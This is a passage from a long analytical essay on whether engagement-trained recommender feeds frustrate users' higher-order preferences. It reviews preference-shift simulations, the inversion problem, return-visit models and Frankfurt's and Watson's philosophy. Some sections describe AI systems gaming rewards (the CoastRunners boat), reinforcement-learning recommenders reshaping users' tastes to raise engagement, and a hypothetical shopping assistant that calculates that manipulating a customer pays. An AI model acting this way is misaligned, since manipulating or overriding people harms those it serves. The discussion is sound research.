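Brown's premises, if true, show that feeds fail to track higher-order preferences, but they don't show whether feeds change anyone's desires. Krook and Blockx's term "bypassing" could mean that feeds don't take second-order desires into account, which is Brown's point, or that they prevent people from forming any, which is a much stronger psychological claim. The stronger claim can't be true of everyone, because Ellie House's recommendations prompted her to think about who she was, and people who limit their own screen time have usually formed some view about their habits.

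Schuster and Lazar suggest how feeds might weaken the capacity for such reflection. They treat paying attention to the right things as a skill that needs practice. When cars partly drive themselves, drivers tend to stop monitoring them closely enough to step in when something goes wrong. By analogy, people who let a feed direct their attention may get worse at judging what deserves it. Some of the evidence they cite is about heavy media multitaskers, who were more easily distracted than other people in a 2009 study. But distractible people may simply multitask more.

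They concede that their evidence is "indirect and correlative", partly because no major platform gave independent researchers the access needed to run proper experiments. They argue that it would be perverse to absolve the platforms just because outsiders can't prove causation. That is a good argument for opening the platforms to researchers, but it isn't evidence of what the researchers would find.

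### From poor evidence to "by design"

Even if behavioural signals are poor evidence of second-order desires, it doesn't follow that feeds foster misalignment, meaning that they lead people to act against those desires more often than they otherwise would. A library that shelves novels by the author's surname doesn't use any information about its readers' second-order desires, and nobody thinks that alphabetical order leads readers to act against them. Brown needs a further premise, that feeds trained on behaviour err mostly in one direction, favouring the things people wish they didn't want.

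Lerman (2026) argues for that premise in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*. The argument uses a common psychological shorthand in which System 1 is fast, automatic thinking and System 2 is slow, deliberate thinking. System 1 reactions, such as a flash of anger or envy, are more frequent than considered judgements and vary less from person to person. This makes them easier to predict, especially when people have too much to look at. A recommender trained to predict behaviour will therefore mostly model fast reactions. The feed then shows more of what provokes those reactions, and the resulting behaviour becomes the next round of training data.

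Lerman calls the resulting mismatch functional and "not intended", since the system does what its engineers trained it to do. This also seems the most charitable reading of Brown's phrase "by design". Schuster and Lazar add a commercial reason for the mismatch to persist: platforms earn money from engagement whether or not users endorse it.

Lerman's paper, however, is a framework and research agenda and reports no new measurements. It cites an experiment called MusicLab, in which people evaluated songs by unknown artists, ranked by how often earlier participants had downloaded them. A few songs came to dominate, and a song's success varied widely between identical set-ups. MusicLab shows that feedback loops are powerful among real people, but it measured the popularity of songs and doesn't show that fast reactions crowd out considered ones.

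Automatic reactions are also not necessarily unwelcome. Laughing at a friend's joke is automatic, for example, and most people are glad to be amused. If Lerman is right, feeds are biased towards automatic reactions, but this conflicts with people's higher-order preferences only to the extent that they would rather not have those reactions.

Defenders of the platforms can also dispute the first premise. Brown quotes Thorburn and colleagues as saying that "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement". The clickbait penalty in the simplified value model would lower the score of the headline about the 1990s celebrity, and YouTube and Meta also rank partly by predicted survey answers. So the premise holds only if it says that platforms optimize mainly for engagement, and how much this qualification weakens the premise depends on weights that platforms rarely publish.

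But neither measure amounts to tracking higher-order preferences. The clickbait penalty reflects the company's judgement about quality, which happens to match what some users wish they wanted. The surveys mostly elicit lower-order preferences, as would some of Brown's own suggested questions, such as "Would you like to see more diverse content?"

The reply is therefore compatible with the claim that current feeds aren't designed to track higher-order preferences. But it casts doubt on the claim that feeds frustrate those preferences by design, because a feed with strong enough penalties and survey terms might satisfy many of them by accident.

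### How a recommender can gain by changing its users

A feed may also change its users' preferences, which researchers call preference shift. The worry is that a system rewarded for engagement can get more of it by making its users easier to predict, even if no one at the company intends this.

A hypothetical user watches quarrel videos but wishes she didn't. On three evenings in ten, she acts on that wish and closes the app. If each evening she stays gives the platform one point of engagement, it gets about 70 points over 100 evenings.

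Now suppose the feed spends the first 20 evenings showing her comedians who mock people for worrying about screen time. She likes these less and stays only half the time, which earns the feed 10 points. But the comedians persuade her to stop minding the quarrels, and she stays for 95 percent of the remaining 80 evenings, which earns 76 more. The total is 86, and she no longer has the higher-order preference that made her an unreliable viewer.

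Whether a recommender does this depends on how far ahead its training counts rewards. A "myopic" system compares only tonight's expected points, 0.7 against 0.5, so it never shows the comedians. Reinforcement learning, a method in which a system tries out actions and training strengthens those that lead to high rewards, can count the total over many evenings. Sequences that happen to leave users more predictable will score well, so training will favour them.

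Schuster and Lazar compare this with an OpenAI experiment using the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The company rewarded its system for scoring points, expecting higher scores to mean better racing. The system instead steered the boat in circles, crashing into objects that scored points, and outscored most human players without ever finishing the race.

### Simulated users who change their tastes

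The best-known test of this idea used simulated users. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle. An item is worth more to a user the closer its direction is to theirs, and can have negative value if it points the other way. All the users start near 130 degrees. At each step the recommender offers a selection of items, the user picks one, and the user's taste moves a little. Carroll and colleagues adapted the rule for this movement from an economic theory. Users drift towards tastes they expect the feed to satisfy, while giving some weight to the tastes they already have.

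Users in some parts of the circle choose more predictably than users in others. A parameter, β, controls this, with peaks of 1 at 80 degrees and 4 at 270 degrees. For example, a user who sees two equally common items, worth 1 and 0 to them, picks the better one with probability e^β / (e^β + 1), which is 73 percent when β is 1 and 98 percent when β is 4. A recommender can therefore earn more from users whose tastes have moved to a predictable region.

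Carroll and colleagues scored the items users picked by the users' tastes at the time (the measure of engagement), by the tastes they started with, and by the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Recommender | Value by current tastes (engagement) | Value by starting tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
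| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning, trained on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning produced 31 percent more engagement than the myopic system, but it did so by shifting users' tastes into one small region. The items users ended up choosing had almost no value by the standard of their original tastes. The myopic system shifted tastes in the same direction, but much less.

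The system in the last row was rewarded on all three scores, which discouraged it from moving tastes far. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight. Engagement was about 8 percent lower than with the myopic system but nearly 30 percent lower than with ordinary reinforcement learning, a drop that a company might not consider slight.

The simulation supports the claim that if people's tastes respond to what they see in roughly this way, and predictable people are more profitable, then ordinary training can produce a system that changes people's tastes to increase profit. Both conditions are assumptions. The program determines how the simulated users' tastes change, and Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which a system trained by reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate. They also say that the extent of manipulative influence in practice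 "has yet to be measured".

A further limitation, more important for Brown's argument, is that the simulated users have tastes but no opinions about their tastes. The simulation therefore can't show a feed frustrating or changing a higher-order preference. The example of the invented user who stopped minding about quarrels extends the same reasoning to higher-order preferences, but Carroll and colleagues did not simulate such a user.

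### Evidence since 2022

*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) describes two ways to model how preferences change. Researchers can borrow a theory from psychology or from the study of how opinions spread, or they can learn the pattern from data. Carroll and colleagues propose learning it from data, but so far they have tested this with data from simulated users.

Later simulations have more lifelike users. *SimUSER* (2025) used language models to simulate film viewers, and in one test its recommender offered them only action and horror. The 50 simulated viewers came to rate those genres more highly, particularly after more than 20 pages of recommendations. This resembles the way people grow fonder of things they see repeatedly, but further validation is needed, according to the paper. A language model may also behave this way because its training data contains many descriptions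 of people doing so.

*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which users sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to keep their preferences from changing too much. A user who adapts this strategy over time limits the drift better than one who follows a fixed policy, at least when all other users are passive. These users have something like a higher-order preference, since they care how their own preferences change. If real people resist in this way, models with passive users will overestimate how much a feed can change people's preferences.

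The strongest evidence comes from an experiment with X users, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned Americans to X's algorithmic feed or to a chronological one for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the experiment. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement and moved political opinions to the right. An overall index of their views on policy and current events shifted by 0.12 standard deviations, a small effect. They were also 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow a conservative account.

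Switching the algorithm off for people who were used to it had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to people continuing to follow the accounts that the algorithm had led them to follow. Compared with any simulation, this is much better evidence that a feed can change people and that turning off the algorithm may not change them back.

But the experiment doesn't confirm the theory of preference shift. The algorithm promoted conservative posts, and opinions may have changed because people read them. The result doesn't show that people with changed opinions were easier to predict, or that the change caused the rise in engagement.

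The researchers also didn't ask participants whether they wanted their opinions to change. They found no significant effect on which party people identified with or on hostility between the parties. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that deeper political identities may take longer than several weeks to change. Higher-order preferences may also change slowly, since Ashton and Franklin describe them as more stable than ordinary preferences. Researchers would have to measure them directly to find out, probably over a longer period.

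### Telling manipulation from welcome change

Some people want their tastes to change, so even a large and well-measured shift wouldn't show that a feed had wronged anyone. Suppose a listener finds jazz baffling but wants to learn to like it. A music service starts her on tuneful recordings and gradually moves to more difficult ones, and after six months she loves them. Over the same period, a video feed keeps showing quarrels to the viewer who wishes they bored her, and she comes to crave them. Repeated exposure changed a taste and raised engagement in both cases, but only the jazz listener wanted the change.

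Ashton and Franklin conclude that causal analysis alone cannot separate welcome shifts in a user's preferences from unwelcome or manipulative ones, and that the only way to do so is to learn the user's meta-preferences, or higher-order preferences. They call Carroll and colleagues' reasoning promising but object to using random recommendations as the standard for how tastes would "naturally" develop. A listener who has come to love jazz has moved far from where random songs would have taken her, so her progress would look suspicious under this standard.

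The simulation's figures support their objection. The items chosen under the penalised system were worth 6.21 by users' starting tastes but only 5.28 by their current ones. A music service built like this might keep recommending the jazz lover's old favourites long after she had tired of them.

Carroll and colleagues have a partial defence, because they offer their standards as a cautious way to flag shifts for further investigation and accept that some flagged shifts will be harmless. Their standards can detect unusual shifts in taste, but they can't determine whether the user is glad of them, and Ashton and Franklin seem right on that point.

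Their "only" is harder to defend. How a preference changes can matter as much as what it changes into. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call people's views about this "preference-change preferences". The jazz learner might welcome a guided introduction to the genre but object if the service had hidden all her other music until she gave in. Ashton and Franklin discuss such preferences too, so they could say that their test already covers this case. The test is less useful when someone has no view about their own preferences, like Frankfurt's wanton addict. A platform that quietly cultivated a taste for gambling in such a person would violate no meta-preference, but would still seem to manipulate them.

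Ashton and Franklin suggest that recommenders ask for consent. If a recommender could predict how an item would change a user's preferences, it could ask beforehand whether the user was comfortable with that, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. This depends on predictions that nobody has yet shown to work on real people.

They also admit that a recommender could change people's meta-preferences first and then satisfy them. After spending 20 evenings watching comedians mock her scruples, the viewer would sincerely say that she is happy to like quarrels. Recording her answer before she first opens the app would avoid this problem, but that answer could become outdated because people also change their minds for good reasons. The jazz learner, for example, may decide after a few months of honest effort that she would rather spend the time on something else.

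## The case for inferring the reasons behind behaviour

Brown's argument against predictive feeds assumes that a recommender cannot track desires it cannot infer from its data. Some computer scientists and economists think the data are more informative than this suggests. In their view, platforms go wrong by treating behaviour as a direct record of what people want. A platform with a realistic theory of why people click and scroll could often infer what they want from that behaviour.

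Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain the mistake with a bowl of potato chips. A party guest has eaten nearly all of them without noticing. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping the host will move it. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, a refill would probably be welcome. The host can't tell these cases apart by checking how much is left.

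Their model assumes a platform whose only aim is to make its users happy, so greed does not cause the platform's mistake. Even a browser plug-in that re-ranked a feed on its user's behalf would make the same mistake if it could learn only from engagement.

### Two selves in one session

The model treats each user as two decision-makers, an impulsive one called system 1 and a forward-looking one called system 2. The user sees items one at a time, and four quantities determine what happens:

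- v is the average value of an item to system 2, for as long as system 2 is interested.
- q, the "span", is the probability after each item that system 2 still wants another.
- p, the "moreishness", is the probability that an item appeals to system 1. When it does, the user goes straight on to the next item before system 2 can consider leaving.
- W is what the user could have gained by spending the time on something else.

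A session has two phases. While system 2 is interested, which lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, each item brings a net benefit of v − W. Then system 2 has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to appeal to system 1. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, which are worth nothing to system 2 and cost W each. Adding the phases together gives the expected length of the session, T, and its expected utility, S:

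E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

E[S] = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 can foresee all this. If a visit would have negative utility, the user doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero.

The table applies the formulas to three invented feeds, with W set to 1.

| Feed | p | q | v | Expected items | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2 | 5.25 | 4.75 |
| Chips | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
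| Salad with a longer span | 0.2 | 0.886 | 2 | 9 | 8.5 |

On the chips feed, the user wants five items and gains 1 unit of value from each. They then view four more on impulse and lose 1 unit on each, which leaves a total of 1. They spend little more than half as long on the salad feed and get nearly five times as much value from it.

Suppose a platform that serves salad changes its feed, and the average session lengthens from 5.25 items to 9. The platform may have switched to chips or found salad that stays interesting for longer. Utility falls to 1 in the first case and rises to 8.5 in the second, but the average session length is the same in both.

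If the platform keeps making the chips feed more moreish, sessions lengthen until p reaches 5/6, about 0.83. The average session is then ten items long and worth nothing to the user. At 0.84 a visit has negative utility, so the user stops visiting, even though the platform's main measure of success has risen steadily until then. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this explains why some of the heaviest users suddenly announce they are deleting their accounts.

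### When engagement is a good guide

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging feed differs from the best feed for the user, the engaging feed is more moreish than the best one, or it has a longer span and a lower value per item, or both.

A longer span can do harm even when the user has no impulses. Suppose a cyclist wants to fix a brake and p is zero, so they never watch anything against their better judgement. A clear set of videos with v = 5 and q = 0.5 takes two videos on average and has a utility of 8. A rambling series with v = 1.5 and q = 0.9 takes ten videos on average and has a utility of 5. A platform that maximises viewing time will pick the rambling series, and critics who concentrate on impulses will miss this kind of failure.

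Maximising engagement nearly maximises utility if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. For example, suppose moreishness (p) never exceeds 0.05, value (v) stays within 0.05 of 2, and the best feed for the user would hold them for five items on average. The theorem behind this result then guarantees that maximising engagement reduces the user's utility by at most about 0.6, out of a possible 5 or so.

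Minimising moreishness isn't always best either, because gripping content is often more enjoyable. Suppose q is 0.8, and v rises steadily from 2 to 3 as p rises from 0 to 1. The user does best when p is about 0.55, where a visit is worth 6.5, compared with 5 when p is 0. A platform that maximises session length would raise p to about 0.9, where a visit is worth nothing to the user.

Kleinberg and colleagues make the contested assumption that system 2's preferences are the person's "actual" preferences, so their model counts everything a user watches after system 2 loses interest as a loss. This doesn't fit someone who is glad that one more funny clip kept them watching. System 2's preferences are reflective but lower-order, because they are about what to watch and for how long. The model leaves out preferences about preferences, such as a viewer's wish that quarrels bored her.

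In the model, system 2 also has full control over whether to open the app and accurately forecasts what will happen if it does. Many people open apps out of habit, but Kleinberg and colleagues leave habit formation to future work.

### The inversion problem

The same three researchers, joined by the economist Jens Ludwig, later named the general difficulty in *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023). They define an inversion problem as one where the goal involves a mental state that behavioural data don't measure directly. They compare it to sonar. A submarine commander receives only the times that sound waves take to return, and needs a physical model of how sound travels through water of a given temperature, pressure and salinity to convert those times into distances. Interpreting clicks also requires a model, though this is easier to overlook because their meaning seems obvious.

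Their main example is an imaginary "smart pantry" that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. This works well for milk, but the owner can't resist Doritos and has been coping by buying only a few small bags. When those run out quickly, the pantry starts ordering large ones. More data would improve its forecasts of what the owner eats but wouldn't reveal that the owner wanted to eat less. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Human bias in algorithm design*, likewise attribute this kind of failure to psychological biases in behaviour rather than to weak technology.

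Adding terms to a value model doesn't by itself solve an inversion problem, which arises because nobody has measured what matters. A formula that balances clicks, comments and shares still balances things the platform has measured.

Kleinberg et al. suggest comparing behaviours that involve different amounts of thought. Clicking is nearly automatic, while reading an article to the end or commenting on it may be more deliberate. If people click on certain posts far more often than they finish them, they are probably clicking on impulse. The platform could then give more weight to the deliberate behaviour, but that would only reduce the bias from impulse. To estimate what people would choose without that bias, the platform needs a mathematical theory of how it shrinks as choices become more deliberate, and psychological theories are seldom that precise. Commenting is also a doubtful example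 of deliberate behaviour, since angry people comment a great deal and may think no more before commenting than before clicking.

Other clues come from how people respond to changes in the app. Kleinberg and colleagues propose inserting breaks into a feed to give system 2 a chance to leave. If many users quit at the break, the feed was probably moreish. If autoplay increases the viewing of celebrity gossip much more than the viewing of science videos, gossip is probably the more moreish of the two. A platform can also count how many people visit at all, because longer sessions and fewer visitors suggest that the content resembles chips. These methods all rely on revealed preferences, but use a theory to interpret them.

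Asking people would often be quicker. Users of the chips feed watch nine items on average but want to watch five. If they report this accurately in a survey, the platform can work out that p/(1 − p) is 4, so p is 0.8. It needs to survey only some users, because it can predict the others' answers from their behaviour, as YouTube and Meta already do. Kleinberg et al. also suggest small surveys for this purpose, so this kind of inference depends on stated preferences and is hardly an alternative to them.

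Inferring the reasons behind behaviour has had modest success in search engines. People tend to click on results near the top of the page even when better ones appear lower down. Researchers measured this bias by tracking users' eyes, and engineers then built ranking systems that allow for it. This was relatively easy because engineers can move the same result up or down and see how much its clicks change. They have no similar way to remove a user's weakness for Doritos. Kleinberg et al. acknowledged in 2023 that most of the methods their approach needs did not exist yet.

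### Return visits

One later proposal looks at when people come back. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, who all worked at Meta, assume that impulsive enjoyment makes people more likely to return soon afterwards, while real usefulness has a more lasting effect. They model the rate of visits at time t as:

λ(t) = μ + Σ (α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s))

The sum covers every past visit, and s is the time since that visit. The baseline rate is μ. Each visit triggers on average α₁ further visits through impulse and α₂ through usefulness, and both numbers depend on what the user saw. The impulse effect fades at rate β₁, and the usefulness effect fades at a slower rate, β₂.

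In their simulations, β₁ was 4 and β₂ was 1. If we measure time in days and a visit has equal α's, the impulsive effect is four times as strong as the lasting one right after the visit, but a day later the lasting effect is five times as strong as the impulsive one. A platform could therefore learn which content is useful by looking at what people saw on the visits that still bring them back days later.

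Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, enough data will reveal both effects. In simulations, recommending items by the recovered utility gave users the highest utility possible. Recommending by engagement gave them little more than half of that, even when their impulses and interests conflicted only slightly. When the two effects faded at the same speed, the method could not separate them reliably.

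Inferring these reasons takes a great deal of data. One experiment used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, all from a single simulated user. Someone who opened an app 20 times a day would need 140 years to produce that many sessions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from similar users, which would help. Their proof also assumes that what people see does not depend on when they previously visited, but real recommenders constantly adjust to recent activity.

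Even with unlimited data, we could identify only a fast effect and a slow one, and calling the slow one utility is a further assumption. A smoker may keep buying cigarettes for decades despite the harm, and someone who meets a spouse through a dating app will probably stop using it because it worked. Agarwal and colleagues say that they do not model long-term addiction, and that users may keep returning even if the platform fails to serve their long-term goals. They cite evidence that usefulness and long-term retention tend to go together, and expect return visits to be a better guide to utility than engagement is, on average. That is plausible for a news app, but much less so for a gambling app.

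### Inferring motives from a computer screen

Language models allow a more direct approach, because they can read a record of what someone did and propose a reason for it. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents its system as a response to the inversion problem. The system takes screenshots of a person's computer over several days, and a language model turns them into factual observations. A second model groups observations that conflict or recur and suggests a motive, which the researchers call an insight, for each group. It then repeats the process on the insights to find patterns that last more than a day. In one case, the system connected a participant's habits of checking Instagram likes, coding rankings and other people's salaries, and inferred that this person judged themselves by external measures.

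Nine participants rated these insights and the output of an earlier system, which mostly reported facts, on a scale from −3 to 3. For revealing something important about who the participants were, the insights averaged 1.17 and the earlier system's output averaged −0.37. The insights scored lower for accuracy, at 1.30 against 1.72. That difference was not statistically significant, but such a small study could easily miss a real loss of accuracy.

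Zhao and colleagues then used the insights to guide a personal assistant, and 12 other people rated the actions it proposed. On a seven-point scale, these actions scored 4.60 for addressing underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for those proposed by an assistant that had only information about the task. Both sets of actions scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. This is encouraging evidence that using inferred motives can work better than using task data alone, though the test involved an assistant rather than a feed.

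Some of the insights are rather general. The system inferred that one participant "pursues multiple commitments without a single clear focus", which is probably true of many university students. People readily accept such descriptions as specific to them, so a stricter test would also have asked participants to rate insights about somebody else.

The system's output also included value judgements. It described one participant's cooking with friends as in tension with his research and implied that this was a problem, which led him to wonder whether his life was in disarray because he cooked too much. He agreed that the two competed for his time but not that this was bad. The researchers instructed the model to look for tensions, so it is likely to find inner conflict even if the person feels none. Only the participant could say whether the judgement was right, and the study measured accuracy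 by asking the participants.

### One behaviour, many explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a theorem that limits every method that relies on behaviour alone. The paper models a person as a reward function, which specifies how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into actions and contains all of the person's rationality and irrationality. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour and has to infer both parts from it.

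Suppose a user can either watch quarrels or close the app. She watches every evening and closes the app every morning. At least four explanations fit this behaviour.

| What she values | How she decides | What would serve her |
|---|---|---|
| Watching in the evening, closing the app in the morning | Picks what she values more | Quarrels in the evening |
| Closing the app in the evening, watching in the morning | Picks what she values less | Quarrels in the morning |
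| Neither option over the other | Watches in the evening and closes the app in the morning, whatever she values | Nothing in particular |
| Closing the app at both times | Picks what she values more unless she is tired, as she is every evening | Help with closing the app in the evening |

The theorem shows that this can always happen, because for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. The proof is short, since one can always choose a planner that produces the behaviour regardless of the person's values, as in the third row. Watching her for longer wouldn't help, because the theorem holds even for an observer who knows what she would do in every situation.

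Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well, fails here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the first three contain almost nothing else, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The fourth is more complex because it must also include facts about tiredness and its effects. Reversing both the values and the decision rule in any sensible explanation also gives another that predicts the same behaviour and takes hardly any extra code to describe.

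They prove that the crude explanations are close to the minimum length in any reasonable programming language. They conjecture that a realistic account of a human being would be much longer, and support this by pointing out how intricate human biases are. For instance, an irrelevant number can influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account would have to give the size of each effect.

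The dispute about feeds is between the first explanation, which takes the user's behaviour at face value, and the fourth, which attributes it to a lapse of self-control. The theorem implies that neither a critic nor a platform can establish from viewing records alone whether she is acting against her preferences. The platform can argue that the first explanation is simpler, but the second, that she picks whatever she values less, is equally simple, and nobody seriously believes it.

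### What can break the tie

People infer one another's wishes all the time and often agree, so something must narrow down the possibilities. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational. These assumptions cannot come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few of them, with enough data, would let us infer the rest.

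The methods described above already rely on assumptions of this kind. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the forward-looking self has the actual preferences and that a break lets it take over. Agarwal and colleagues assume that lasting effects indicate utility. These assumptions are reasonable, but the methods' results depend heavily on them, and a company that adopted them would be making a value judgement about its users. People disagree about such judgements. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

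A stated preference can also help us choose between these explanations. If the user says, "I wish I had closed the app last night", the fourth explanation looks much more plausible than the first. Her statement is itself behaviour, and some planner would make her say the opposite of what she thinks, so we need to assume that people usually report their preferences truthfully. That assumption is much smaller than a complete theory of human bias, and most of us already make it in ordinary conversation.

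Her answer isn't conclusive, because people's judgements about their own values and rationality can change for trivial reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann mention one study in which the order of the questions changed the answers, and another in which some participants changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. But even an unreliable answer can distinguish between explanations that fit years of viewing records equally well.

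### Learning a weakness in order to exploit it

Knowing how people depart from their own preferences lets a platform help them or take advantage of them. On the chips feed, a platform that sees only session lengths will keep making the content more moreish until the user quits. If the platform also knew the user's values of p, q and v, it could stop at a p just below 5/6, where sessions are longest and she gains almost nothing. Better inference would then remove her only protection, the platform's ignorance of how far it could go. Agarwal and colleagues similarly warn that a company that wanted more daily users could rely on the impulsive effect to keep bringing people back.

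Armstrong and Mindermann show that even a system meant to satisfy people's preferences may have reason to override them. Suppose a shopping assistant can either leave a customer alone, which is worth 50 by her existing wishes, or use manipulative advertising to make her want something that is easier to supply. The assistant assigns a 5 percent probability that the new wish is what she really wants in that situation, in which case satisfying it is worth 100. Otherwise, the result is worth 49 by her original wishes. The expected value of manipulating her is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 49 = 51.55, so the assistant does it, even though it calculates a 95 percent chance of leaving her slightly worse off.

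The numbers are invented, but the reasoning applies whenever a system can create wishes that are easy to satisfy. If people are irrational, the system has a further incentive to intervene, because it could get them more of what they want by making their decisions for them. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that a robot serving human preferences as well as possible "would take control away from an irrational human". They add that their mathematics does not yet capture ideas such as self-determination, which most people would want to appeal to here.

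A recommender can also use knowledge of people's weaknesses to protect them. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, simulated users whose habits compete with their long-term goals. One part of the recommender was rewarded when users accepted its recommendations, and the other when they avoided long sessions. In an early version, many users eventually left the platform altogether. Training the two parts together substantially reduced addiction-like behaviour and, according to the researchers, did not sacrifice engagement. However, the comparison system was deliberately aggressive, with both parts pursuing engagement, so the results don't show how much the paired system would improve on an ordinary feed. The protection would also last only as long as the company kept rewarding the second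 part for helping users avoid long sessions.

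## Should higher-order preferences take priority?

Suppose a user named Ruth wishes she wanted only serious news, but most evenings she watches comedy clips, and they cheer her up. Even if a platform knew for certain both what she wants and what she wishes she wanted, it would still have to decide what to show her. Brown's complaint about predictive feeds gives a wish like Ruth's more weight than her actual tastes. That priority needs an argument, because a preference doesn't become more important just by being about another preference.

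### Frankfurt on identification

In Frankfurt's account, the unwilling addict identifies with his desire to refrain, which makes it more truly his own than the craving. According to Pomona College's course notes, Frankfurt held that people exercise freedom of the will by aligning their will with their second-order volitions, and that someone without this freedom "feels its lack". A wanton, by contrast, "does not care about his will", according to a passage quoted in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*.

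On this view, a platform that relies only on what Ruth watches treats her like a wanton. It responds to whichever desire is strongest at nine in the evening and ignores which desire she wants to act on.

But Frankfurt was explaining what it is to act freely, and he didn't claim that second-order volitions are wise. He allowed that people can form them capriciously, without much thought about what is at stake. Other people also shouldn't enforce a person's wish just because it is truly that person's own. Ruth might wholeheartedly endorse a plan to get up at five every morning, but that wouldn't entitle her neighbour to ring her doorbell to wake her.

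### Sen's rankings of rankings

Sen's metarankings, the rankings of rankings he proposed in *Rational Fools*, capture something that a single preference ranking leaves out. Ruth could have any of these tastes, among others:

| Possible taste | Likes best | In between | Likes least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's present taste | Comedy | A mixture | News |
| A more balanced taste | A mixture | News | Comedy |
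| The taste Ruth wants | News | A mixture | Comedy |

In her metaranking, the taste she wants to have comes first, the balanced taste second and her present taste last. A platform that recorded only her present taste would miss this ranking. Silva-Leander (2011), in *Revealed Meta-Preferences*, formalised part of Sen's critique in an attempt to build a non-utilitarian standard of welfare.

However, a metaranking compares tastes, and the platform has to choose what to show tonight. If it shows only news, Ruth gets the evening she likes least given her present taste. That may be worthwhile if watching news gradually makes her enjoy it. If it doesn't, she has spent the evening bored and still wants comedy. So the metaranking indicates how Ruth would like her tastes to change, but it doesn't follow that the feed should treat her as if they already had.

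### Why markets may supply unwanted desires

In *Preference Pollution*, the economist David George (2001) uses the standard economic definition of efficiency to argue that markets ignore people's desires about their desires. Under this definition, an outcome is inefficient if some change could make one person better off without making anybody worse off.

Suppose a feed could strengthen Ruth's appetite for comedy, which would earn the platform an extra £3 a year from advertisers. Ruth would pay up to £10 a year to prevent this. If she paid the platform £5 a year to leave her tastes alone, both would gain. But nobody offers her that deal, so the platform strengthens the appetite, and the cost to Ruth doesn't appear in its accounts. A factory that doesn't have to compensate people downstream has a similar incentive to pollute a river.

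George applies the argument to gambling, credit and entertainment, among other things. Markets do have some reason to supply the desires people want to have. Wine courses and music lessons, for example, sell new tastes to people who want them. The problem arises when a seller profits from an unwanted desire and the customer has no practical way to charge the seller for it.

Where George's argument works, it is a good reason to count higher-order preferences, but it doesn't give them priority. Ruth's £10 outweighs the £3 that the stronger appetite would earn the platform. If it would earn the platform £12, she couldn't offer enough to prevent it.

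### Why stop at the second order?

Ruth may also wish she could enjoy a comedy clip without wanting to want something better. This third-order preference opposes her wish about news, so if higher-order preferences always take priority, the recommender would show her comedy again, though a fourth-order preference could reverse that.

Frankfurt saw this difficulty in 1971 and answered that people can end the series by committing themselves decisively to a first-order desire, which settles all the higher questions at once. In a 1987 essay, he compared this with checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column twice and got the same total could always add it up again, but it isn't arbitrary to stop if she is confident that another check would give the same total.

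Frankfurt's reply seems a fair description of how people settle such questions, but it bases a preference's authority on commitment rather than on its order. People can commit themselves without any higher-order preference. Someone may love slapstick all their life without ever wondering whether to love it. And if Ruth's wish to want news is only a twinge of guilt at bedtime, Frankfurt's reply gives it no authority, even though it is a second-order preference.

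Gary Watson argued in *Free Agency* (1975) that second-order desires are still desires, so bringing them into a conflict only adds more competing desires. He proposed that authority comes from a person's values, which are the principles and ends she would say, when calm and not deceiving herself, make for a good and defensible life. People can want things they don't value at all. In one of his examples, a squash player who is losing badly longs to smash his racquet into his opponent's face.

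Watson also observed that people making a decision usually ask what is most worth doing, not which of their desires they want to act on. If Ruth concludes that tonight's election results matter more than a sketch show, she has formed a reflective preference, but it is a lower-order one about what to watch. Her wish to want news may come from the same value as that conclusion, such as being an informed citizen, and in that case the wish gets its authority from the value. A platform designed to serve Ruth's values could learn a good deal about them without asking about her higher-order preferences.

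A person's values don't always determine which preferences are truly their own either. Watson conceded in 1987 that people sometimes do something wholeheartedly because it is fun, even though they don't consider it the best thing to do, and don't feel estranged from it. Ruth might put comedy near the bottom of a list of worthwhile pursuits, and her enjoyment of it could still be fully her own.

### Wishes that come from shame

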